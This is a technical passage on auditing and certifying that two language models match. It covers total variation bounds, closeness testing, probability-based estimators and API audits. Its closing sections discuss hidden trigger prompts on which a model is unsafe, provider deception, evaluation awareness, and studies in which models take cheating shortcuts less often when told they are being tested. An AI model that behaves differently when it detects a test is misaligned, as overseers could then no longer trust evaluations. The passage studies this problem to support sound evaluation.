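A single measurement can be separating if it has enough possible outcomes. Such a measurement corresponds to keeping the full row of verdicts on each response, rather than to one yes-no test. For a system with $d$ levels, the best single measurement has a $C$ of about $\sqrt{\pi d/2}$, or about 40 for a thousand levels. Aubrun and Lancien (2014) prove in *Locally restricted measurements on a multipartite quantum system* that the number of measurements must be exponential in $d^2$ for $C$ not to grow with $d$.

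The most striking case is *data hiding*. Two laboratories each hold one part of a quantum system, and each part has $d$ levels. Each laboratory can measure only its own part, but they can telephone each other as often as they like and choose later measurements based on earlier results. A joint measurement on both parts can distinguish two states, called the symmetric and antisymmetric states, every time. Without a joint measurement, the laboratories could make the same standard measurement on each part and compare results. The results never agree in the antisymmetric state and agree with probability $2/(d+1)$ in the symmetric state, so this strategy has a bias of $2/(d+1)$. The bounds reported by Matthews and colleagues show that no local strategy has a larger bias. With $d=100$, the laboratories guess correctly 51% of the time.

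This pair shows that $C$ is at least $(d+1)/2$ for local measurements. Matthews and colleagues also proved that $C$ is at most about $12.4\,d$, so this pair is within a constant factor of the worst case. *Global vs. Product Observables in Bipartite Quantum Systems* (Li and Shi, 2026) has since reduced the upper bound to $\sqrt2\,d$.

Hiding also works for typical pairs of states, not only specially designed ones. Aubrun and Lancien show that if we draw two states of such a system uniformly at random, then with high probability the best joint bias stays above a fixed constant while the best local bias is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The difference between the states must have high rank, though, because local measurements keep at least a fraction $1/(18\sqrt r)$ of the distinguishing power when that rank is $r$. The rank has the same role as the number $k$ of responses on which two models differ.

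### What carries over to ordinary probability

Lami, Palazuelos and Winter (2017), in *Ultimate data hiding in quantum mechanics and beyond*, work with a wide class of probabilistic theories that includes both quantum theory and ordinary probability. All but one of Matthews and colleagues' basic results about these norms hold throughout this class. They also give an ordinary-probability example much like our noisy grader, with two responses and a single test that passes one response with probability $\varepsilon$ and never passes the other. If one model always gives the first response and another always gives the second, their TV is 1 and their gap is $\varepsilon$, so the ratio is $1/\varepsilon$. (Their figure is $(2-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, because they let the guesser start with unequal odds.) Fixing the number of responses therefore puts no limit on $C$ if the tests can be arbitrarily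 weak.

Data hiding itself does not carry over to text, because two people who each hold half of a text can read their halves to each other over the telephone and then apply any test to the whole. In the parity example, the bits protect the secret only until their owners pool them. Quantum laboratories can't pool their states over the telephone, because a measurement disturbs the state and reveals only part of it. What they can distinguish also depends on when they communicate. Aubrun and Lancien construct pairs of states that the laboratories can tell apart perfectly if the second one receives the first one's result before choosing its measurement. If both have to choose in advance, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$.

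Something similar does happen to text if a grader must score the two halves separately, each from −1 to 1, and multiply the scores. If the halves have $n$ and $m$ possible values, Li and Shi give a short argument that some such grader's expected score differs between the models by at least $2\,\mathrm{TV}/\min(n,m)$. This grader gives the half with fewer possible values a 1 if it equals the value that contributes most to the difference between the models, and a 0 otherwise. It scores the other half with the best test for that value. For two halves of 125 Llama 3 tokens, $\min(n,m)$ is about $10^{638}$, so the guaranteed difference is too small to be useful.

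Bounds that depend on the dimension also don't apply to systems with infinitely many levels, such as light in an optical fibre. For these, Lami (2021), in *Quantum data hiding with continuous variable systems*, limits the average energy of the states instead. Hiding states very effectively from local measurements requires very high energy, so limiting the energy acts as a limit on the effective dimension. In ordinary probability, infinite sets of responses also require some restriction on the models.

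### Bounds from weaker distances

Since TV is so hard to estimate from samples, Sriperumbudur and colleagues look for lower bounds on it in terms of distances that are easier to estimate. On our scale, where TV runs from 0 to 1, the first is

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MMD},$$

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy for any kernel that gives a response a similarity to itself of at most 1. The second combines the Kantorovich distance $W$ with the *Dudley metric* $\beta$, whose family contains functions for which the largest absolute value and the steepest slope add up to at most 1:

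$$\mathrm{TV}\ge\frac{W\beta}{2(W-\beta)}.$$

This second bound can be exact even when both distances are tiny. When one model always writes "Do take it with alcohol" and the other always writes "Do not take it with alcohol", $W$ is 0.004 and $\beta$ is about 0.003992, and the bound gives exactly 1, the true TV. But it depends on the difference $W-\beta$, which here is about 0.000008. For models whose answers vary, a very small sampling error in either distance would make the result useless.

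Both inequalities can show that two models differ, as a failed battery does, but neither can show that they are close. No general inequality in the other direction is possible. Bariletto and Walker (2026), in *On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence*, illustrate this with numbers between 0 and 1 drawn from the density $1+\cos(2\pi jx)$. As $j$ grows, the density oscillates faster, so probability has to move less far from each peak to the nearest trough to make the distribution uniform. The Kantorovich distance from the uniform distribution is therefore only $1/(\pi^2j)$, or about 0.001 at $j=100$, while the TV is $1/\pi\approx0.32$ for every $j$. The ratio of TV to Kantorovich distance is $\pi j$, which has no upper limit.

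The best test for this pair passes the numbers at which the oscillating density is above 1, and these form more and more separate intervals as $j$ grows. Bariletto and Walker prove more generally that if a sequence of densities approaches a limit in the weak sense that the Kantorovich distance measures here, but not in TV, then the boundary of the set that the best test passes grows without bound. The size of the boundary is the number of its points on a line, its length in a plane, and its area in space.

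Smoothness assumptions give a converse because they exclude such oscillation. For two densities $f$ and $g$ on an interval, let $S$ be the total amount by which $f-g$ rises and falls, including any jumps at the ends. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{SW/2}.$$

To prove this, we blur both densities by averaging each over a window of half-width $r$ around every point. Blurring changes $\int|f-g|$ by at most $Sr/2$, and after blurring the integral is at most $W/r$. The smallest possible sum of these two terms is $\sqrt{2SW}$, and TV is half the integral. If $S=10$ and $W=0.001$, TV is at most about 0.07. In the cosine example $S$ is $4j+2$, so the bound stays near 0.45 while $W$ shrinks. Bariletto and Walker describe a more general bound by Chae and Walker (2020), in which TV is at most a constant times a power of $W$, where the constant depends on how smooth the densities are. *Estimating causal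 distances with non-causal ones* (2025) extends it.

For text, the corresponding assumption would be that similar responses have similar probabilities. Fluent models routinely violate it, since a correctly spelled sentence is usually far more probable than the same sentence with a letter missing. We can instead rely on the set of responses being finite, as the earlier bound of $1{,}000\,W$ for the edit distance does. Certifying a TV of 0.01 with that bound requires showing that $W$ is below 0.00001, and estimating $W$ that precisely may be infeasible. If we represent responses as points in a bounded region of $D$ dimensions, with $D>2$, Sriperumbudur and colleagues' bound on the estimation error from $n$ samples shrinks only as $n^{-1/D}$. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many samples.

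## What access to probabilities adds to access to responses

An evaluator can try to estimate the total variation distance (TV) directly instead of bounding it through a battery. For long text, this takes infeasibly many samples if the evaluator sees only responses. If the evaluator can also look up the probability that each model assigns to a response, fewer than a thousand samples are enough on any one prompt, however many responses are possible.

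### Responses alone

In *closeness testing*, an algorithm receives samples from two unknown distributions over $N$ outcomes. With high probability, it must accept if the distributions are equal and reject if the total variation (TV) distance between them is at least $\varepsilon$.

Passing such a tester is enough to certify that two models are close. If the tester rejects every pair with a TV distance of $\varepsilon$ or more at least 95% of the time, an evaluator whose models pass can state with 95% confidence that their TV distance is below $\varepsilon$.

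However, the certificate requires a very large number of samples. According to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021), that number is, up to a constant factor, the larger of $N^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ and $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of possible outputs and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For outputs of 250 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, $N$ is about $10^{1277}$, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires about $10^{853}$ samples.

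Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, argue that testing whether two distributions are close can take at least about $\sqrt N$ samples. They compare the uniform distribution on all $N$ outcomes with the uniform distribution on a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance between the two is one half. But until some outcome repeats, a sample from either is a random list of distinct outcomes, so the two can't be told apart. Repeats become likely only after about $\sqrt N$ draws.

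Real models concentrate their probability on far fewer than $10^{1277}$ responses, but still too many for sampling to be practical when answers are long. With an average of one bit of uncertainty per token, a 250-token answer has roughly $2^{250}$ likely versions, and the square root of that is about $10^{37}$. Sampling is practical for short answers. Canonne, Jain and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how widely a known reference distribution spreads its probability, and this bound is small for a multiple-choice question.

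A closeness tester may also reject two models whose TV is only 0.001, and two versions of a model almost never have exactly the same output distribution. A *tolerant* tester must accept pairs whose TV is below one threshold and reject pairs whose TV is above a higher one. If the lower threshold is half the higher one, the number of samples needed rises to about $N/\log N$. Estimating TV to within a fixed error takes about as many.

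### Estimating TV from ratios of probabilities

Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, study *dual access*, in which the evaluator can draw samples and also look up the probability of any outcome. TV equals $P$'s total surplus on the responses it favours. Taking out a factor of $P(y)$ turns this sum into an average:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_{y:\,P(y)>Q(y)}\bigl(P(y)-Q(y)\bigr)=\sum_y P(y)\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right).$$

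The right-hand side is the expected value of $\max(0,\,1-Q(y)/P(y))$ when $y$ is drawn from $P$. The evaluator draws a response $y$ from $P$, looks up $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$, and records the resulting value. A response with $P(y)=0$ is never drawn, so there is no division by zero.

In the medical example, a refusal has probability 0.3 under $P$ and 0.1 under $Q$, so it scores $1-0.1/0.3=2/3$. The other two responses are no more likely under $P$ than under $Q$, so they score 0. The mean score under $P$ is $0.3\times 2/3=0.2$, which equals the TV.

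Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. To estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2(0.05)^2}\approx 738$$

responses. $N$ does not appear in this formula. An error of 0.01 requires about 18,400 responses. For a certificate, only an upper bound is necessary, and with 600 responses the TV is at most the average score plus 0.05.

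If the two models are exactly equal, even fewer responses suffice. No score exceeds 1, so if the TV is at least 0.01, at least 1% of responses have a positive score. An evaluator who sees 300 responses that all score zero can conclude with 95% confidence that the TV is below 0.01. Canonne and Rubinfeld show that with dual access, closeness testing takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries and estimation on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and that neither rate can be improved.

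*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the evaluator must look up the next-token probabilities at every position. Generating a response of $n$ tokens takes $n$ lookups, and scoring it under both models takes $2n$ more. For 738 responses of 250 tokens, that is about 554,000 lookups, although a model can score a finished response in one pass. Price and colleagues prove that the worst case requires on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ lookups. In their hard examples, the models differ only at the last token after a long hidden string, and each lookup reveals only about one bit of that string.

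The method also works for agents. A transcript's probability includes the environment's replies, but if the environment behaves the same way for both agents, those factors cancel in the ratio. Hidden reasoning is harder to handle, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it. An evaluator who can see the reasoning can count it as part of the response, and the resulting TV is an upper bound on the TV between final answers.

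### Why this does not contradict the impossibility argument

The score $\max(0,\,1-Q(y)/P(y))$ gives each response a number from 0 to 1, so it is a test, and its pass rate under $P$ is the TV between $P$ and $Q$. But no finite battery can bound the TV between arbitrary distributions.

That argument fixes the battery first and then constructs a $Q$ with the same pass rates as $P$. Here the test depends on $Q$, so changing $Q$ also changes the test. For example, Carathéodory's construction gives a $Q$ that matches $P$ on 1,000 tests using at most 1,001 stored responses. If $P$ spreads its probability widely, a response drawn from $P$ is almost never one of those 1,001, so $Q$ almost always gives it probability zero and the score is 1. The estimate is then close to 1, which is correct because $P$ and $Q$ barely overlap.

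The evaluator also never has to work out the score for all $10^{1277}$ responses, only for the few hundred that come up.

### Knowing only one model's probabilities

An auditor checking a service that hosts an open-weight model can run the reference $P$ locally and compute any of its probabilities, but may receive only text from the service's model $Q$. Canonne, Jain and colleagues show that estimating TV still takes about $N/\log N$ samples even with a complete description of $P$. The description reduces the number needed for closeness testing to $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, but that is still about $10^{641}$ for our 250-token answers.

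In the example of the two uniform distributions, suppose $P$ is uniform on all $N$ outcomes and $Q$ on an unknown half. Every response $y$ from $Q$ has probability $1/N$ under $P$, so the auditor learns nothing by looking up that probability. The auditor also needs $Q(y)$, but seeing $y$ once gives almost no information about it. Any score computed from $P$ alone is a test fixed before $Q$ is chosen, so the impossibility argument applies to it.

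An assumption about $Q$ can make up for the missing probabilities. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, learn an approximation of each distribution from samples, then use the approximation's probabilities in the ratio. If $Q$ produces $n$ independent bits, learning it takes only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples. They prove that approximate probabilities are good enough if they are within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ of the probabilities of some distribution whose TV distance from the true one is at most $\varepsilon$.

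### Conditional sampling and chosen prefixes

An evaluator who cannot see probabilities may still be able to restrict what a model produces. In *conditional sampling*, the evaluator names a set of outcomes and receives a draw from the distribution restricted to that set. Canonne, Ron and Servedio introduced this method, and *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) introduced it in parallel.

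Being able to sample from sets of just two outcomes greatly reduces the number of queries needed. To check whether a distribution is uniform on all $N$ outcomes or only on half of them, draw $y$ from it, choose $z$ at random from all $N$, and ask repeatedly for a draw from $\{y,z\}$. If the distribution is uniform on all $N$, $y$ and $z$ each come back about half the time. If it covers only half, $z$ is missing about half the time, and then every draw is $y$. A few dozen queries are enough to distinguish the two cases for any $N$. For two unknown distributions, Canonne, Ron and Servedio give an algorithm that needs about $(\log N)^5/\varepsilon^4$ queries. Since $\log N$ is proportional to the length of the text, the number of queries is no longer exponential in that length.

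With suitable access, an evaluator can supply the beginning of a response and let the model continue, which restricts sampling to responses with that beginning. The evaluator can't similarly restrict sampling to an arbitrary pair of long answers. Asking the model to choose between them changes the prompt, and therefore the distribution.

*Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) shows that such prefix queries are enough for closeness testing. It uses the fact that the TV between two models' response distributions is at most the sum, over positions, of the expected TV between their next-token distributions, when the text so far comes from one of the models. So if two models are at least 0.05 apart on 250-token answers, their next-token distributions are at least 0.0002 apart on average. The evaluator can sample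 a text from that model, cut it at a random position and compare how the two models continue it. The paper replaces the next-token TV with a measure that lets the evaluator detect small differences in rare tokens with fewer queries.

Price and colleagues estimate TV distance with about $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ prefix queries, where $K$ is the largest number of tokens that can come next. They note that Qwen's developers recommend sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 151,643.

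The table shows what these formulas give for 250 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The numbers are rough because they leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. The prefix row assumes $K=20$ for estimation.

| Access | Closeness testing | Estimating TV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses from both models | $10^{853}$ | $10^{1273}$ |
| Full description of one, responses from the other | $10^{641}$ | $10^{1273}$ |
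| Continuations of chosen prefixes from both | 1.7 million | 500 million |
| Responses and their probabilities from both | 20 | 400 |

A chat service that accepts only complete user messages does not allow prefix queries, because any text the user pastes in becomes part of the prompt.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Auditors of open-weight models usually have the reference's probabilities and the service's text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test for this situation:

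1. For each of 100 prompts, get one response from the service and 100 from the reference.
2. For each token in a response, find its rank in the reference's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The response's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. Find the fraction of reference scores that lie below the service's score, breaking ties at random.
4. If the models are equal, these fractions are approximately uniform between 0 and 1. Reject if the 100 fractions are too far from uniform.

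If every response had its own score and the auditor knew the exact distribution of scores, uniformly distributed fractions on a prompt would imply that the two models have the same output distribution on that prompt. In practice, many responses share a score. The paper uses log-rank as the score because it separated models best among five candidates.

In the experiments, the share of requests that the provider sends to an altered model ranges from 0% to 100%. The table compares the test's power, averaged over these shares at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with that of the sample-only test of Gao and colleagues.

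| Alteration | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit compression, so passing the rank-based test is weak evidence against it.

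Sending each prompt once makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise, but it also limits what the audit can establish. Suppose a provider generates one genuine response to each prompt, stores it and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. An auditor who sends each prompt once receives exactly what an honest provider would send, yet on each prompt the TV between the stored response and the reference is close to 1. No test that uses a single response per prompt can rule this out, however many prompts it includes.

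### Sharing the random seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness from the comparison. Many serving systems add random noise, determined by a number called the seed, to each logit and pick the token with the largest total. If the provider uses a seed that the auditor knows, the auditor can run the reference model over the provider's text and work out which token should have come next at each position. Where the tokens differ, the auditor records how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for the expected one.

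More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor, but the mismatches still carry a lot of information. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the uncompressed model almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method works less well when auditors accept a wide range of hardware as honest. Under those conditions, the main version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one Qwen model.

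A shared seed also gives an upper bound on TV, without any probabilities from the provider. Suppose the two models give different responses with probability $r$ when run on the same random seed. Any test scores the two responses the same when they match, and at most 1 apart when they do not. Its pass rates on the two models therefore differ by at most $r$, so TV is at most $r$. The evaluator can estimate $r$ from several hundred seeds, whatever $N$ is.

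For long answers, small numerical differences make this bound useless. If each token matches independently with probability 0.98, a 250-token answer matches in full only 0.6% of the time, and the bound on TV is 0.994. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would require a match rate of about 99.98% per token. For five-token answers, a 98% match rate gives a bound of about 0.10.

The bound covers only requests whose seed the auditor chose. At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed because the model should always pick the most likely token. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

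### Missing and noisy probabilities

The ratio estimator requires both models' probabilities for every sampled response, but the service does not need to score arbitrary text. Since TV is symmetric, the evaluator can draw responses $y$ from the service's model $Q$ and average $\max(0,\,1-P(y)/Q(y))$. The service then only has to return the probabilities of the tokens it generated, and these must include the effects of temperature and other sampling settings.

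Some services report probabilities only for the most likely tokens, say the top five. If a response contains a token outside the list, the evaluator can give the whole response a score of 1. This can only raise the average, so the upper bound on TV remains valid, but it can be much looser. If one token in 1,000 falls outside the list, about 22% of 250-token responses contain at least one such token, and the bound may rise by up to 0.22.

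Truncation in the sampler itself is less of a problem for TV than for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many developers use instead. If one service samples from the top 20 tokens and another from the top 30, the divergence is infinite in one direction. Price and colleagues prefer TV partly because it changes little when the extra tokens are rare.

The same weights can give slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. An error of $s$ in the logarithm of the ratio changes a score by at most $s$, but errors can add up over a long response. Over 250 tokens, errors of 0.001 per token add up to 0.25 if they are all in the same direction, and typically to about 0.016 if they are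 independent.

Noise tends to make equal models look different. Price and colleagues found that a model compared with itself has a positive estimated TV until the evaluator averages repeated lookups. They compared several ways of computing attention in a transformer. With more repetitions, the estimated distance between two settings that ran the same code fell to the level of a model compared with itself, while the estimate for two settings that ran different code settled at a higher value. If the noise averages out to zero and its relative variance is $\sigma^2$, about $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ lookups are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For $n=250$ and a relative error of 5%, the noise increases the number of lookups by about 60%.

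Two models with different tokenisers may split the same text into different tokens, so the evaluator has to compare probabilities of text rather than of tokens. A model might write "unhappy" as a single token or as "un" and "happy", and its probability of writing the word is the sum of the probabilities of the two splits. Long text has too many splits to add up. The evaluator can still get a valid upper bound by sampling from $P$ and comparing the probability of the exact tokens $P$ wrote with $Q$'s probability for its own standard split of the text. Any response that $P$ wrote in a non-standard split gets a score of 1. These shortcuts can only raise the average score, so the upper bound remains valid.

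Evaluators also need to decide whether formatting differences count. In the live audits with the rank-based test, the sample-only test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in 19% of trials. The service was omitting the space at the start of each response, and restoring it reduced the sample-only rejection rate to 21%. The missing space alone makes the TV 1, so an evaluator who considers it harmless should remove leading spaces from both models' responses before comparing them.

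### Whether to trust reported probabilities

Dual access assumes that the reported probabilities belong to the model that wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write the response with a cheap model, run the claimed model over the finished text and report the claimed model's probabilities. Every ratio would then be 1, and the estimated TV would be 0. Karvonen and colleagues note that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so this deception could cost the provider less than generating the response with the claimed model.

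An auditor might notice that the text is, on average, too improbable under the claimed model. But in one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the reference. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance, while the shared-seed test still detected the compression.

A provider can also send internal fingerprints, which are compressed copies of numbers the network computes while processing the text. In the same paper, fingerprints from two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression of the network. These fingerprints show that someone ran the right network on the text, but not that the network wrote it.

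A developer comparing two versions of its own model can run both sets of weights, so it does not depend on anyone else's reports. The same is true of a regulator or auditor with both sets of weights, if those are the weights in use.

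## Untested prompts and behaviour that changes under test

A certificate for one prompt does not extend to any other, and users will send a deployed model millions of untested prompts. An evaluator who draws test prompts at random from the deployment distribution can still bound the average total variation distance (TV) between two models over all prompts, without assuming a model class. The guarantee weakens or disappears if the test prompts come from a different distribution. Models that recognise tests make this problem worse.

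### What agreement on random prompts certifies

Suppose both models are deterministic, as models at temperature zero nearly are. On each prompt, their responses are either the same (a TV of 0) or different (a TV of 1). The average TV over the deployment distribution $\pi$ is therefore the *disagreement rate* $r$, the probability that the models disagree on a prompt drawn from $\pi$.

An evaluator draws $n$ prompts independently from $\pi$. The chance that the models agree on all of them is

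$$(1-r)^n\le e^{-rn},$$

which is at most 5% if $r\ge \ln 20/n$. So if the models do agree on all $n$ prompts, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that

$$r<\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Agreement on 3,000 prompts certifies a disagreement rate below 0.001. A few disagreements raise this bound but do not invalidate the certificate. For $n$ prompts, the bound is about $4.7/n$ with one disagreement and about $10.5/n$ with five, or 0.0035 with five disagreements in 3,000 prompts.

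This works for any two deterministic models because the evaluator compares whole responses and draws the prompts after both models exist. The impossibility argument for a single prompt, by contrast, relies on constructing a model to match a battery that is already known. Each new comparison needs new prompts, because a developer who has seen the 3,000 prompts could train the next version to agree on exactly those.

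For models that sample their responses, the evaluator can use the ratio estimator if both models' probabilities are available. If each response is to a new prompt drawn from $\pi$, the mean score estimates the average TV over $\pi$. The required sample sizes are the same as for one prompt, and 3,000 scores of zero certify an average TV below 0.001.

### Test prompts from another distribution

Many evaluators have no real traffic to sample from. They draw prompts from some other distribution $\mu$, such as a benchmark. Suppose no prompt is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in the test, so that $\pi(x)\le B\mu(x)$ for every $x$. If $D$ is the set of prompts on which the models disagree, then

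$$\pi(D)=\sum_{x\in D}\pi(x)\;\le\;B\sum_{x\in D}\mu(x)=B\,\mu(D)<\frac{3B}{n}.$$

With $B=20$, agreement on 3,000 prompts gives a bound of 0.02 instead of 0.001, and a bound of 0.001 then requires 60,000 prompts. We can't remove the factor $B$ without further assumptions, because the models may disagree on exactly the prompts that are $B$ times more likely in use than in the test.

$B$ is hard to establish because nobody knows the probability of each individual prompt. An evaluator can sort prompts into groups, such as by language, and assume that the test prompts within each group are typical of real ones. $B$ is then the largest ratio of a group's share of use to its share of the test. If 5% of real prompts but only 1% of test prompts are in Portuguese, $B$ is at least 5. When some prompts occur in use but never in the test, no finite $B$ exists. If those prompts make up at most a fraction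 $\eta$ of use, the evaluator can set them aside, and the bound becomes $\eta+3B/n$.

None of these bounds limits the TV on the worst prompt. If two models disagree only on prompts containing a phrase that occurs once in a million requests, a sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including it, and finding the phrase by trial and error can be infeasible. Even an average disagreement rate just below 0.001 means nearly 10,000 disagreements a day on a service with 10 million daily requests.

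### When the test rarely includes the prompts that matter

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a lower bound on an evaluator's error when test and use differ in this way. A safe model and an unsafe model have the same output distribution except on a set of *trigger* prompts. A test prompt is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a prompt in use is a trigger with probability at least $\delta$. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to a customer in a snowy region, so $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\delta$ is close to 1.

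The evaluator wants to estimate the model's expected loss in use, where the loss on each prompt is between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the difference between the unsafe model's expected loss on trigger prompts and its expected loss on other prompts. The two models' expected losses in use then differ by at least $\delta L$.

A *passive* evaluator draws $m$ prompts from the test distribution and observes the responses. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error is at least

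$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for one of the two models. The reason is that with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the sample contains no trigger. The responses then have the same distribution whichever model wrote them, so they can't help the evaluator decide between two values that are $\delta L$ apart. Whatever the estimate, its distances from those two values add up to at least $\delta L$, and average at least $\delta L/2$. This argument actually gives a bound of $(\delta L/2)(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Srivastava's constant is half as large because the proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint.

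For example, suppose an assistant mishandles 80% of requests of a certain kind and handles everything else correctly, so $L=0.8$. Such requests make up 5% of use but only one in 10,000 test prompts, and the evaluator runs 2,000 prompts. The chance that none of them is a trigger is $0.9999^{2000}\approx0.82$, and Srivastava's bound is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{4}\times0.82\approx0.0082.$$

The safe model never fails, while the unsafe one fails on 4% of requests. No method can have an expected error below 0.8 percentage points for both models (1.6 points with the larger constant).

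In this example $B$ is at least $0.05/0.0001=500$. If $B$ is exactly 500, perfect results on 2,000 prompts certify only that the failure rate in use is below $3\times500/2000=0.75$. The evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including a trigger. At that sample size, $3B/n$ is 0.05, the triggers' actual share of use.

An *adaptive* evaluator may try any prompt and choose each one in the light of earlier responses. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava chooses the trigger set at random, in such a way that each new prompt is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of what the evaluator has already learned. The chance of finding a trigger in $m$ attempts is then at most $m\varepsilon$, and the expected error is at least

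$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound has $\varepsilon$ where the passive one has $\delta$, because a set that includes each prompt with probability $\varepsilon$ makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of use on average. It is therefore much weaker. With the numbers above it is 0.000016, which matters only for very serious harms or very heavy use. The theorem also requires real use to be spread over far more than $m$ different prompts, a condition Srivastava does not state. If users sent only 100 different prompts, an evaluator could try all 100 and make no error.

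Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can be unsafe on every prompt it receives in use even though no evaluator with realistic computing power can tell it apart from a safe model by its responses.

### How realistic the assumptions are

These are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The passive bound depends mainly on the assumption that the evaluator's prompts almost never include the rare condition. An evaluator who suspects that snow matters can test in snow. If a model passes all 300 prompts drawn from the suspect group, its failure rate within that group is below 1% with 95% confidence, however rare the group was in the original test.

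The bound is also close to zero if the evaluator can sample from real use. Triggers then make up the same share of test prompts as of prompts in real use, and the bound is at most about $L/(4em)$ whatever that share is, where $e\approx2.718$. For 3,000 prompts and $L=1$, that is 0.00003. So the passive bound is a serious obstacle only for conditions that nobody thinks of or that a test can't reproduce.

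To address this problem, Srivastava suggests looking inside the model, and analyses a *probe*, a detector that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a prompt is a trigger. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, the paper's formula gives about 1.5 million prompts from use, and as many test prompts, to estimate the expected loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But an evaluator with prompts from use could run the model on them and grade the responses directly, which requires only about 18,400 prompts by Hoeffding's inequality. In this theorem, the probe therefore adds little to the benefit of having prompts from use.

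### Models that recognise tests

It is hard to make a test look exactly like real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, from clues such as exam-style questions or an implausible scenario. An evaluation-aware model is still a map from prompts to distributions, provided we count the system prompt, files and tool results as part of the prompt. But we can no longer assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, or even from distributions related by a known factor $B$. If nearly every test prompt contains clues that real prompts lack, $B$ is very large or infinite. A model that behaves differently without those clues has triggers in Srivastava's sense, with $\varepsilon$ near 0 and $\delta$ near 1.

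*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the company's safety documentation, notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Awareness does not necessarily change behaviour, so cheema separates it from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A certificate needs invariance, which an aware model can have. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used readouts of the model's internal activity, a judge linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction.

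Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small study of tasks that tempt a model to cheat, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two versions was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. The study covers a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a sentence unrelated to the task can double the battery distance between two versions.

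The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure had a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. So evaluators can't assume that models always do better in tests than in real use, or correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

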